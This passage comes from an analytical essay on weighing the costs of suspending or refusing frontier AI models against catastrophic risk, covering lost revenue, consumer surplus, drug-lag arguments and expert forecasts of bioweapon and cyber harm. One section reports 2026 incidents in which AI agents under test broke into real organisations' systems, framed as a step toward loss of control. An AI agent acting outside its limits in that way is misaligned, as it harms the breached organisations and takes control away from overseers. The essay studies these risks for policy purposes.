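Even the $130 million is a loss to Anthropic and not necessarily to society. If a customer moved to OpenAI, its spending went there too, and economists don't count such transfers between firms as a loss to society. Anthropic also saved the cost of running the model and could use the computing capacity for other customers. The loss to society is the profit that no other firm gained, plus whatever customers lost by working with a weaker tool.

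Revenue is a poor measure of that second part. Suppose a programmer pays $200 a month for a model that saves ten hours of work worth $60 each. If the fallback costs the same and saves nine hours, the suspension costs the programmer $60 a month, much less than the $200 in revenue. If another customer paying $200 has a $5,000 job that only the suspended model can finish, that customer loses up to $5,000. The social loss can therefore be smaller or larger than the revenue.

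Having to switch away from a model also disrupts the companies that use it. National Law Review advised companies to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 and disable or reroute it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that when Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, the output of Italian programmers fell by about 50 per cent for two business days and then recovered. Researchers described in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) concluded from share prices that the month-long ban also hurt Italian firms. Most of the disruption comes at the start, so an 18-day suspension may cause nearly as much as a six-month one. Refusing to approve a model that nobody has used yet causes no such disruption.

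### Did programmers get less done?

The suspension was also a natural experiment, because it took a model away from its users for reasons unrelated to their work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days on sale and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua counted 19 days without access, because Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. Almost all of the Fable 5 users switched to other Claude models during the suspension, and about three-quarters of their recorded work in that period was attributed to Opus 4.8.

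Hua measured the share of developers' pull requests, or proposed changes to a software project, that were accepted within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Fable 5 had scored 10.8 points above Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard coding test. An analyst who converted that lead into dollars would have predicted a loss from the suspension that does not appear in the developers' records.

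Acceptance rates are a crude measure, however. These developers already got about 93 per cent of their changes accepted before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers accepted their own changes in 95 per cent of cases, so acceptance mainly shows that the developer was satisfied. A model that saved everyone an hour a day, or wrote safer code, could leave these figures almost unchanged. Hua's study is also a preprint and covers only programming. It gives good reason to reject the largest claims about the benefits lost in the suspension, but it can't show that nothing was lost.

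Good substitutes reduce both the benefits lost through a refusal and the harm it prevents. If GPT-5.5 could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did, as Anthropic argued, users who needed that ability lost very little. A developer cannot consistently claim that its model is irreplaceable for customers but easily replaceable for criminals, unless it can show that the two groups use different abilities. An official needs the same evidence to claim that customers could easily replace the model but criminals could not. Refusal makes most sense when other models can match a model's everyday usefulness but lack its dangerous ability.

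### Delay and permanent loss

A delayed model still brings benefits later, so the cost of a delay depends on what happens after the delay ends. Suppose a model would bring its users $100 million more than the alternatives in its first quarter on sale, and that this amount would rise by $100 million each quarter to $500 million in the fifth, after which a better model replaces it. A permanent refusal would cost users $1.5 billion.

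A three-month delay could cost between $25 million and $500 million. If the replacement still arrives on its original date and users need practice with this particular model to benefit fully, they lose the fifth and most valuable quarter, worth $500 million. If they can practise on other models in the meantime, they lose only the first quarter, worth $100 million. If the replacement is also delayed by three months, users get all five quarters three months late, which costs about $25 million at a discount rate of 7 per cent. Britain's safety regulator makes this last assumption when it tells operators to count little more than the interest on postponed production.

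Frontier models go out of date quickly, so users usually lose less per month from a long delay than from a short one. Zhao also reports that Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. If the June suspension had lasted into August, Fable 5's users would have had a better fallback after six weeks and would have lost less in each further week.

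The exception is a refusal that also holds back a developer's later models, as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could. At an annual discount rate of 7 per cent, a three-month delay costs about 1.7 per cent of the value of what is delayed. That is a small sum for one model, but for all future AI it is 1.7 per cent of a figure nobody knows, so an advocate can assume a value as large as their case needs.

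### What users gain beyond the price

Economists measure a product's benefit to customers by consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay. Many people use chatbots for free, so revenue leaves out much of the value. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion in surplus from generative AI in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue for the main developers (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). In his slides, Collis calculates the surplus by multiplying 82.3 million users by $98 a month for twelve months.

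The $98 comes from surveys in which researchers offer people money to give up AI. For the latest full study, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,908 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. A curve fitted to the answers gave an average value of $124.50 a month per user, or $172 billion a year for 115 million adult users. By July the estimate had risen to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The growth came from new users, while the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

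At $172 billion a year, the surplus over 18 days is about $8.5 billion, nearly four times the revenue figure. But the survey concerned the loss of every chatbot at once, and suspending one model leaves users the rest. The study found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, nor any extra value from using several tools, and it suggests that the average user can switch between them fairly easily. The surplus lost by suspending one model could therefore be a very small part of the total.

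The total depends heavily on the minority of users who value AI highly. Half of all users would give up AI for a month for about $11, and in the slides on the 2024 data 44 per cent would do so for $1. But 12 per cent of the 2026 respondents refused even $500. The fitted curve falls so slowly at high prices that the average depends on where the researchers cut it off. They cut it off at $500, the highest offer. A rough reconstruction of the curve suggests that a cutoff of $1,000 would have raised the total by about half.

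*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post by stevenc81, multiplies the median by the number of users and gets $16 billion instead. A total needs an average, so this isn't a better estimate, but the gap between $16 billion and $172 billion shows how much the total depends on enthusiasts. The survey answers are also all hypothetical, since no one had to give up a chatbot.

The method suits a suspension better than a denial of approval. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked what people would accept to give up something they already had, and people usually demand more for that than they would pay to get it. Nobody yet relies on a model refused before release, so the right measure would be what people would pay to get it, which would probably be lower.

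### From code written to software used

A developer might instead estimate the lost benefits from productivity, for example by counting the code that programmers would have written with the model. The estimated gains are large at the first stage of production and shrink at each later stage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records for more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub with Microsoft data on who used which AI tools. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier.

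Developers who had adopted three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits (saved code changes), worked on 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. An official who measured the gain by commits would get a figure six times as large as one who measured it by releases. The number of new apps in four large app stores had grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

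According to Demirer and colleagues, the shrinkage occurs because people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between AI-written code and output. They estimated that AI writes 29 per cent of the functions Americans publish in the programming language Python, but has raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6 per cent.

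These results don't refute the surplus estimates. Someone who gets a tax question answered in a minute instead of an hour benefits in a way that output figures don't record. Demirer and colleagues also left out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains may lie. Gains from general-purpose technologies often come years later, after firms have reorganised their work around them. Those later gains could be the largest, but a refusal loses them only to the extent that firms needed this particular model to start reorganising.

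### The drug-lag argument

Drug regulation offers the best argument for counting these losses even when they are hard to measure. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used demand curves to estimate what patients would have gained from the missing drugs, then subtracted what they saved by not buying useless ones. He found a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug spending. At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many useful drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a delay that became known as the drug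 lag.

The argument also applies to AI, through medicine and science. International Business Times reports that investors in Anthropic already expect breakthroughs in model intelligence to matter mainly for aims such as disease research. If a treatment saves 10,000 lives a year, a model that made it available one week earlier would save about 190 people. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1.9 billion, much more than Anthropic's likely loss of revenue in June. A regulator who ignored this possibility would make the mistake Peltzman described.

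Critics of the drug-lag argument point out that research became less productive in Britain too during the 1960s, though less sharply, so the American law explains only part of the decline. Faster access also harmed some British patients. Practolol, a heart drug that British doctors prescribed from 1970, turned out to damage patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it a few years later. Wardell could also point to specific drugs already on sale across the Atlantic, and doctors could check whether they worked, whereas nobody can name a treatment that Fable 5 would have produced between 12 and 30 June.

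The full $1.9 billion counts as a lost benefit only if the model would contribute something that Opus 4.8 could not, the discovery would be real, and the week saved would still be saved after years of laboratory work and clinical trials. If the chance of all that is one in a hundred, the expected value is $19 million, and the one in a hundred is itself a guess. The expected harm from a catastrophe is estimated the same way, by multiplying a small and uncertain probability by a very large value.

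The most important difference is who bears the harm. A dangerous drug mainly hurts the patients who take it, and Peltzman believed that doctors and patients would learn to avoid bad drugs without the law's help. A catastrophe from an AI model could kill people who never used it. What users would pay for the model does not reflect this danger to others, so the model can be too risky to sell even if every customer is satisfied. The drug-lag argument shows that officials should count the benefits lost through delay, but it gives much less support to leaving the decision to buyers.

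### Patching software before attackers find the flaws

A refusal also harms defenders, because models that can find software flaws help the people who repair them. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had offered an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. Any customers using Mythos 5 for defence lost it in June. Any flaw that a bank would have patched with it that week stayed open, and an attacker with another tool might have found it first.

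The loss of a model's defensive uses belongs on the safety side of the calculation. A refusal keeps the model from both attackers and defenders, so its safety benefit is the net reduction in risk, which could be negative if defenders would have made better use of the model. An analyst who subtracts the defensive loss there and also lists it among the economic costs counts it twice.

The size of the loss in June is unclear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says defenders were already using other models every day for the kind of work that worried the government, so they probably kept most of what they needed for it. That may not be true of the stronger abilities of Mythos 5, and published accounts do not show how many flaws its users were finding each week. An official could preserve most of the benefit of those abilities by limiting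 the model to vetted security teams, as Project Glasswing did.

### Which parts of the estimate are solid

For a short suspension, officials can estimate most of the lost benefit from facts they can check, including the dates, the developer's sales, and the prices and abilities of the models that remained on sale. For June, these indicate a revenue loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, partly offset by rivals' gains and savings on computing, plus a disruption cost that nobody has measured. Users' own losses are harder to estimate because the surplus studies valued all chatbots together, but the ease of switching suggests they were modest for ordinary work.

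The longer a refusal lasts, the more the estimate of lost benefits depends on guesses about when successor models would arrive, how fast firms would adopt them, and what science they would speed up. Permanently banning a whole class of models could forgo trillions of dollars in benefits or very little, so the benefits are about as uncertain as the risk. The costs of a short suspension are fairly firm compared with the danger, but they are also small enough for a modest reduction in risk to justify them. For a long refusal, a regulator who has to give a range for the chance of catastrophe can fairly ask the developer for a range of benefits too, with the probability of each scientific breakthrough listed alongside its value.

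## Putting a number on catastrophic AI risk

An analyst can put a dollar value on a catastrophic risk by multiplying a few estimates. Suppose officials worry that a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. The analyst estimates how many attacks people attempt each year, how much the model adds to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how many people a successful attack kills. Multiplying the three gives the number of deaths the model is expected to cause each year. The analyst then multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life to get a dollar figure.

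Suppose, using invented figures, that there are five attempted attacks a year, that the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model would then cause, on average, one extra successful attack every twenty years, or 5,000 expected deaths a year. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of $50 billion a year, although in most years nobody would die.

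Each of the three inputs could easily be three times too high or too low.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1.7 | 5 | 15 |
| Added chance of success | 0.33 points | 1 point | 3 points |
| Deaths per successful attack | 33,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | about 185 | 5,000 | 135,000 |
| Value at $10 million a life | $1.9 billion | $50 billion | $1.35 trillion |

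The highest result is more than 700 times the lowest. But if the errors in the three guesses are unrelated, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If the analyst is 90 per cent sure of each threefold range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the result is about 750 to 33,500 deaths. The average is about 9,800, nearly twice the central figure, because the high outcomes raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. A cost-benefit analysis should use the average, so an analyst who reports only the central figure understates the danger.

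Errors in a model's inputs may well be related. An analyst who underestimates how many people want to cause an epidemic may also underestimate how skilled they are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs that could be related rises from ten in a model with five inputs to forty-five in a model with ten.

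Only the deaths a refusal prevents count as its benefit. The three-month refusal in the earlier example, which forgoes $300 million, would be worth about $12.5 billion on the central estimate and $460 million on the lowest, so it passes the cost-benefit test on both. But if attackers could get 95 per cent of that help from another model, those values would fall to $625 million and $23 million. The refusal would then pass on the central estimate but fail on the lowest.

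Officials who say that a risk "resists quantification" can mean any of three things. They may have no data for an input, such as the number of attempts. They may have no agreed model, because experts dispute which events lead to the harm or how those events affect one another. Or they may have no agreed value, because people disagree about what a million deaths are worth or whether to count the unborn. Better testing can supply missing data, and analysts can run rival models side by side, but no experiment will settle how much a society should pay to avoid its own destruction.

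### Asking experts and forecasters

When data on a risk are missing, researchers ask people to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

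Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. By the experts' reasoning, AI had added 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, valued at $12 billion.

The same survey suggests that a refusal might prevent little of that. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' internals private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These safeguards would thus save at least 850 expected lives a year, and refusing every such model as well would save only about 100 more. A regulator could justify requiring the safeguards much more easily than a ban, although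 no AI regulator controls the sale of DNA.

Individual estimates vary widely around these medians. In a later survey of 77 people, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. But a quarter of the group put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

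The survey also compared the group's forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters expected 12 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists made the worst predictions. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, did best but still overestimated the help from AI.

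Experts underestimated how quickly AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. The first error lowers their estimate of the danger and the second raises it, but a regulator who adopted the experts' median would have no reason to expect the two to cancel out. After learning the trial result, those who answered again lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The change was small partly because the figure also includes outbreaks that have nothing to do with AI. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the same forecasters said that a fivefold advantage for AI users in a future trial would raise their median to 0.7 per cent.

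### Models that connect test results to deaths

Some researchers break the risk into parts that people can estimate or test separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled an epidemic started by a lone attacker. His six inputs were the number of people with some relevant training; the shares who could make a virus, get past security and want to try; the chance that the disease spreads; and the number of people it kills. He asked how the result would change if a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and if experts judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

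In that case the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At the $8.75 million per life used by the US emergency agency, the increase is worth about $100 billion a year. The 14,000 is the median of the simulations, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000. A cost-benefit analysis needs the average, which is higher. Multiplying the 1.05 per cent chance by the average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year.

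Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and arrived at a median of 8,000 deaths instead of 14,000. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they had read Righetti's draft first. The superforecasters had also taken part in the institute's full study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which Righetti co-wrote. The institute recommended them to him for the quality of their answers there, and he did not know their views beforehand. His main assumption was that AI would add 10 percentage points to novices' success rate, but the Active Site trial, which used a different set of tasks, found no gain. If a later trial does find one, his model could still be used to convert that result into expected deaths.

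There is more data on cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which analysts choose attack scenarios, split each into stages, estimate the harm without AI, pick test scores that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how a given score would change each stage, and combine the answers by simulation. The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of attack using scores from two security tests, and found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

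Splitting an attack into steps matters because small improvements multiply. If an attack needs ten steps and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. An expert who considered the attack only as a whole could easily miss that a 10-point gain at every step more than triples its chance of success. But if AI cannot help with one very difficult step, the gains elsewhere may hardly matter.

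Murray and colleagues make a good case for using numbers even when they are rough. A prediction that AI will "significantly" raise cybercrime is hard to disprove, but a prediction of ten times the damage is clearly wrong if the damage doesn't change. They also point to aviation, where American rules require that failures that would bring down an aircraft happen less than once per billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test parts and check their estimates against many years of flights, while Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI with which to validate their models.

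*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows the current limits of putting a number on catastrophic AI risk. Its cyber model starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, so the choice of source alone changes the starting point thirtyfold. The researchers' values for how much AI adds are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

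Their model includes a multiplier for how a developer releases an AI model. Public access through the developer's service counts as 1, access for vetted users as less than 1, and publishing the model for anyone to download as possibly more than 1. A regulator needs this figure to choose between a restriction and a ban. If limiting the hypothetical bioweapon model to vetted users cut its multiplier to 0.2, the restriction would prevent 4,000 of the 5,000 expected deaths, and a full ban would prevent only 1,000 more. Anterola and colleagues say this multiplier has the weakest support of all their inputs.

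Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, also found no consensus on whether such models should represent AI risks as chains of events, trees of possible failures or networks in which causes affect one another. Two competent teams could therefore study the same danger and produce figures that nobody can compare. Some of the missing data may also become harder to obtain. To measure what AI adds, analysts need to know how often attacks succeed without it, and soon few attackers may work without it.

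### What the 2026 incidents add

Until this year, analysts had to guess how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, would break into real systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

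Five breaches in roughly six months suggest a rate of about ten a year. With so few events, the 95 per cent range is about three to 23 a year, even if the breaches were independent and companies disclosed all of them. Both assumptions are doubtful, because several of the breaches came from similar mistakes in test design and the developers reported the breaches themselves. Jackson and colleagues warned of this kind of reporting bias and said it is hard to decide how much of an incident to attribute to AI and how much to people. Nobody has published the total number of test runs, which an analyst would need to work out how often a run ends in a breach.

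The incidents give officials evidence for the first step of a loss-of-control scenario, an agent acting outside its limits. A developer can no longer plausibly call that step hypothetical, which matters where the law requires a foreseeable risk. But they provide very little evidence about whether such a breach would ever kill anyone. If none of five breaches became a catastrophe, the true chance that a breach becomes one could be anywhere from zero to 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence.

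Analysts of earthquakes and floods use common smaller events to estimate how likely rare disasters are, because large and small events follow a known pattern. If losses from AI breaches followed a similar curve, analysts could extend it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. On one plausible curve, one breach in 60 would be at least a thousand times worse than the smallest recorded. On another, equally plausible, only one in 30,000 would be. Five breaches are too few to show which curve is right. A mass-casualty attack could also happen without a breach, for instance if a terrorist used a chatbot that stayed within its limits.

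### Can officials use a probability of extinction?

Estimates for the worst outcomes rest entirely on judgement. In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. The participants debated with one another for months and still ended far apart. Policy analysts have used the tournament's figures anyway. Its results on biological risks appear in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which studies whether faster science is worth its dangers, treated the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes as the gold standard, while noting that they were not necessarily correct.

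More recent surveys have produced higher numbers for looser questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions, and gave all 24 more than 5 per cent even with practical precautions. If the risks were unrelated, these figures would imply an almost 90 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the categories overlap, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. If cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, a further $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

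*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports language models' answers to a question about extinction or permanent loss of human control, taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models learned from text that includes debates about these risks, so their answers probably add little independent evidence. Murray and colleagues also use language models in place of experts, but only after checking them against human experts.

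Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as with car insurance, or from a tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Neither is available for human extinction from AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether someone who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates and should prefer policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

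Even the less extreme forecasts are hard to check. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an AI-related epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. Fifty years without such an epidemic would favour the first estimate by less than two to one, so a regulator could still not know which to use.

In a 2025 paper, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell responded to wider calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. They argued that a high bar for evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because evidence is easier to gather for harms that have already happened and are simple to measure, and because companies hold much of it. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The three researchers argued that the first aim of AI policy should be to make companies and governments look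 for evidence.

For the hypothetical bioweapon model, a trial like Active Site's can estimate how much the model raises the chance of success. If the regulator has the burden of proof and nobody has run the trial, the increase is in practice counted as zero. The developer then gains nothing by paying for a trial that might find a large increase. If the developer has the burden, it needs the trial to sell its model, so it collects the evidence.

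The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing for the probability of extinction, because no experiment tests it and the same surveys could support almost any policy. The objection is much weaker for a chain of smaller estimates, some of which a laboratory can check. The Active Site trial found that the experts had been badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust expert guesses, but it also replaced their guess with a measurement. Casper and his co-authors make a stronger case for requiring tests than for refusing a model that nobody has tested.

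An agreed probability of extinction would not settle a refusal either. The tournament's forecasts covered the total risk from AI over many decades, but a regulator needs to know how much of that risk one refusal would remove, and neither group forecast that share. If a refusal removed one-thousandth of the risk, it would be worth about $13 billion on the superforecasters' figure and about $100 billion on the experts', counting only the 330 million people in the United States and ignoring the delay. Both values are far above $300 million, so the dispute between the two groups would not matter. If the refusal removed one-millionth, both would be far below it.

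### What a catastrophe is worth

Catastrophes would be hard to value even if everyone agreed on their probabilities. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies several ways in which standard American methods undervalue them. One is discounting. At $10 million a life, a disaster that kills a million people costs $10 trillion. If it happened a century from now, preventing it would be worth $520 billion today at a 3 per cent discount rate and about $12 billion at 7 per cent. Discounting matters most for extinction forecasts that run to 2100.

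How people look at the risk determines whether the value of a statistical life still applies to mass death. Suppose a refusal lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million Americans by one in 100,000. Each American's chance of dying falls by about three in 100 million, which is smaller than the risks people accept when they take a dangerous job or buy a cheaper car. If people think of the risk as their own chance of dying, the usual figure fits well, and multiplying it by the expected deaths is reasonable.

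The method leaves out the effect of many deaths happening at once. A million deaths in a month might stop hospitals, firms and governments from working, as a million separate accidents over several decades would not, and the survivors would lose far more than the sum of individual losses. British safety regulators make a rough allowance for this by accepting a higher ratio of cost to benefit where an accident could kill many people. The method also overstates what people could pay to remove a very large danger. If a person would pay $100 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, the same rate gives $1 million for a one in ten risk, which is more than most people own.

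The choice of whose deaths to count can affect the estimate more than the value placed on each life. Livermore notes the long debate over whether American climate analyses should include damage abroad. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, tells agencies to focus on people in the United States and report effects elsewhere separately. If the 12,000 extra yearly deaths in Righetti's model fell evenly around the world, about 480 would be in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. The estimated harm would then fall from $105 billion a year to about $4 billion. The main comparison would also leave out foreign users' lost benefits, but that would do little to weaken the case of a developer with mostly American customers.

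The hardest disagreement is over how to count people who don't exist yet. Livermore notes that adding up the value of everyone alive doesn't capture the full harm of extinction, which would also prevent every later generation. If an analyst counted those lives in full, almost any reduction in the risk would justify almost any cost, including that of a permanent ban on AI. But a safer AI might also benefit later generations, so the same method could make a ban look catastrophic.

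In a 2023 paper on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that officials can avoid most of this dispute. They thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive today, already justifies spending much more on prevention than the United States does. They argued that voters would reject the sacrifices required by a policy built on the interests of distant generations, so governments should add only what citizens are willing to pay for humanity's long-term survival.

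Livermore also believes that many precautions would pass a cost-benefit test under current methods. He sees procedure as the main obstacle, because agencies analyse the rules they propose but nobody has to analyse a decision to do nothing. So an official who lets a dangerous model stay on sale never has to put a value on the lives at risk.

Shulman and Thornley's argument still depends on probabilities of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, though tiny ones are enough. At $10 million a life, a one-in-10-million reduction in the chance that everyone in the United States dies is worth $330 million, slightly more than the three-month refusal costs. No laboratory trial or survey could detect a change that small.

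## Deciding when the risk has no reliable number

An official who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe can still use break-even analysis to calculate how large that chance would have to be to justify the cost of a refusal. OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies to use this method when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important, and to calculate how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero.

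A regulator can calculate the smallest reduction in the probability of the feared catastrophe that would justify a refusal. It multiplies the deaths the catastrophe would cause by the value of a statistical life, then divides the forgone benefits by the result.

Suppose a refusal costs $2.3 billion, the amount Anthropic would have lost in June if all its sales had stopped. If a life is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. The refusal is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by at least 1 in 4,300. American agencies have no single official value for a life, but the Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024. At that figure, a reduction of about 1 in 6,000 would be enough.

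The size of the catastrophe matters far more than the dollar value placed on a life. The table values each life at $10 million and uses two costs: the $2.3 billion above, and $130 million, a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic would lose if its customers moved to its other models.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Loss at $10 million a life | Reduction needed if refusal costs $2.3 billion | Reduction needed if refusal costs $130 million |
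|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | None is enough | 1 in 4 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 1 in 4 | 1 in 77 |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 in 430 | 1 in 7,700 |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 77,000 |
| 330 million (everyone in the United States) | $3,300 trillion | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 25 million |

These figures look less strange per person. A cost of $2.3 billion is about $7 for each American, and if a life is valued at $10 million, $7 is a fair price for lowering one's own risk of death by 1 in 1.4 million.

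### When a harm threshold meets a cost test

The first row of the table is a problem for the American bills, which set their threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Preventing fifty deaths is worth $500 million, so a refusal that costs $2.3 billion fails a cost-benefit test even if the disaster is certain and the refusal would prevent it. Preventing many incidents above the threshold would be worth even less, because the bills count a serious injury the same as a death, while the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a life. Preventing fifty-one of those injuries would be worth some $54 million. The alternative threshold, $1 billion of property damage, is also less than half the cost of the refusal.

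A refusal that costs $2.3 billion has to prevent 230 certain deaths to break even. If it lowers the probability of the disaster by only one percentage point, the disaster has to kill 23,000 people. A strict cost test would replace Congress's threshold with a much higher one, which would rise as the model became more popular. Officials could act against a little-used model that endangered fifty-one people but not against a popular one that posed the same danger.

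Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids this because its emergency orders have no cost test. If Congress added one, or if a judge weighing hardships under Anthropic's draft required the benefits to exceed the company's losses, the figure of 50 would matter very little for the models most people use.

Break-even analysis also lets the analyst choose the size of the catastrophe. A developer's economist can assume 50 deaths and a safety campaigner a million, and both can do the arithmetic correctly. Evidence about a model seldom settles which size is right, since a test showing that it helps novices grow a virus doesn't show how far the virus would spread. An honest analyst would consider several sizes of disaster and add up the benefits of making each less likely. If a refusal lowers the chance of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a separate disaster with 10,000 deaths by 1 in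 50, the two reductions are worth $1 billion and $2 billion. Neither alone would justify a refusal that costs $2.3 billion, but together they would.

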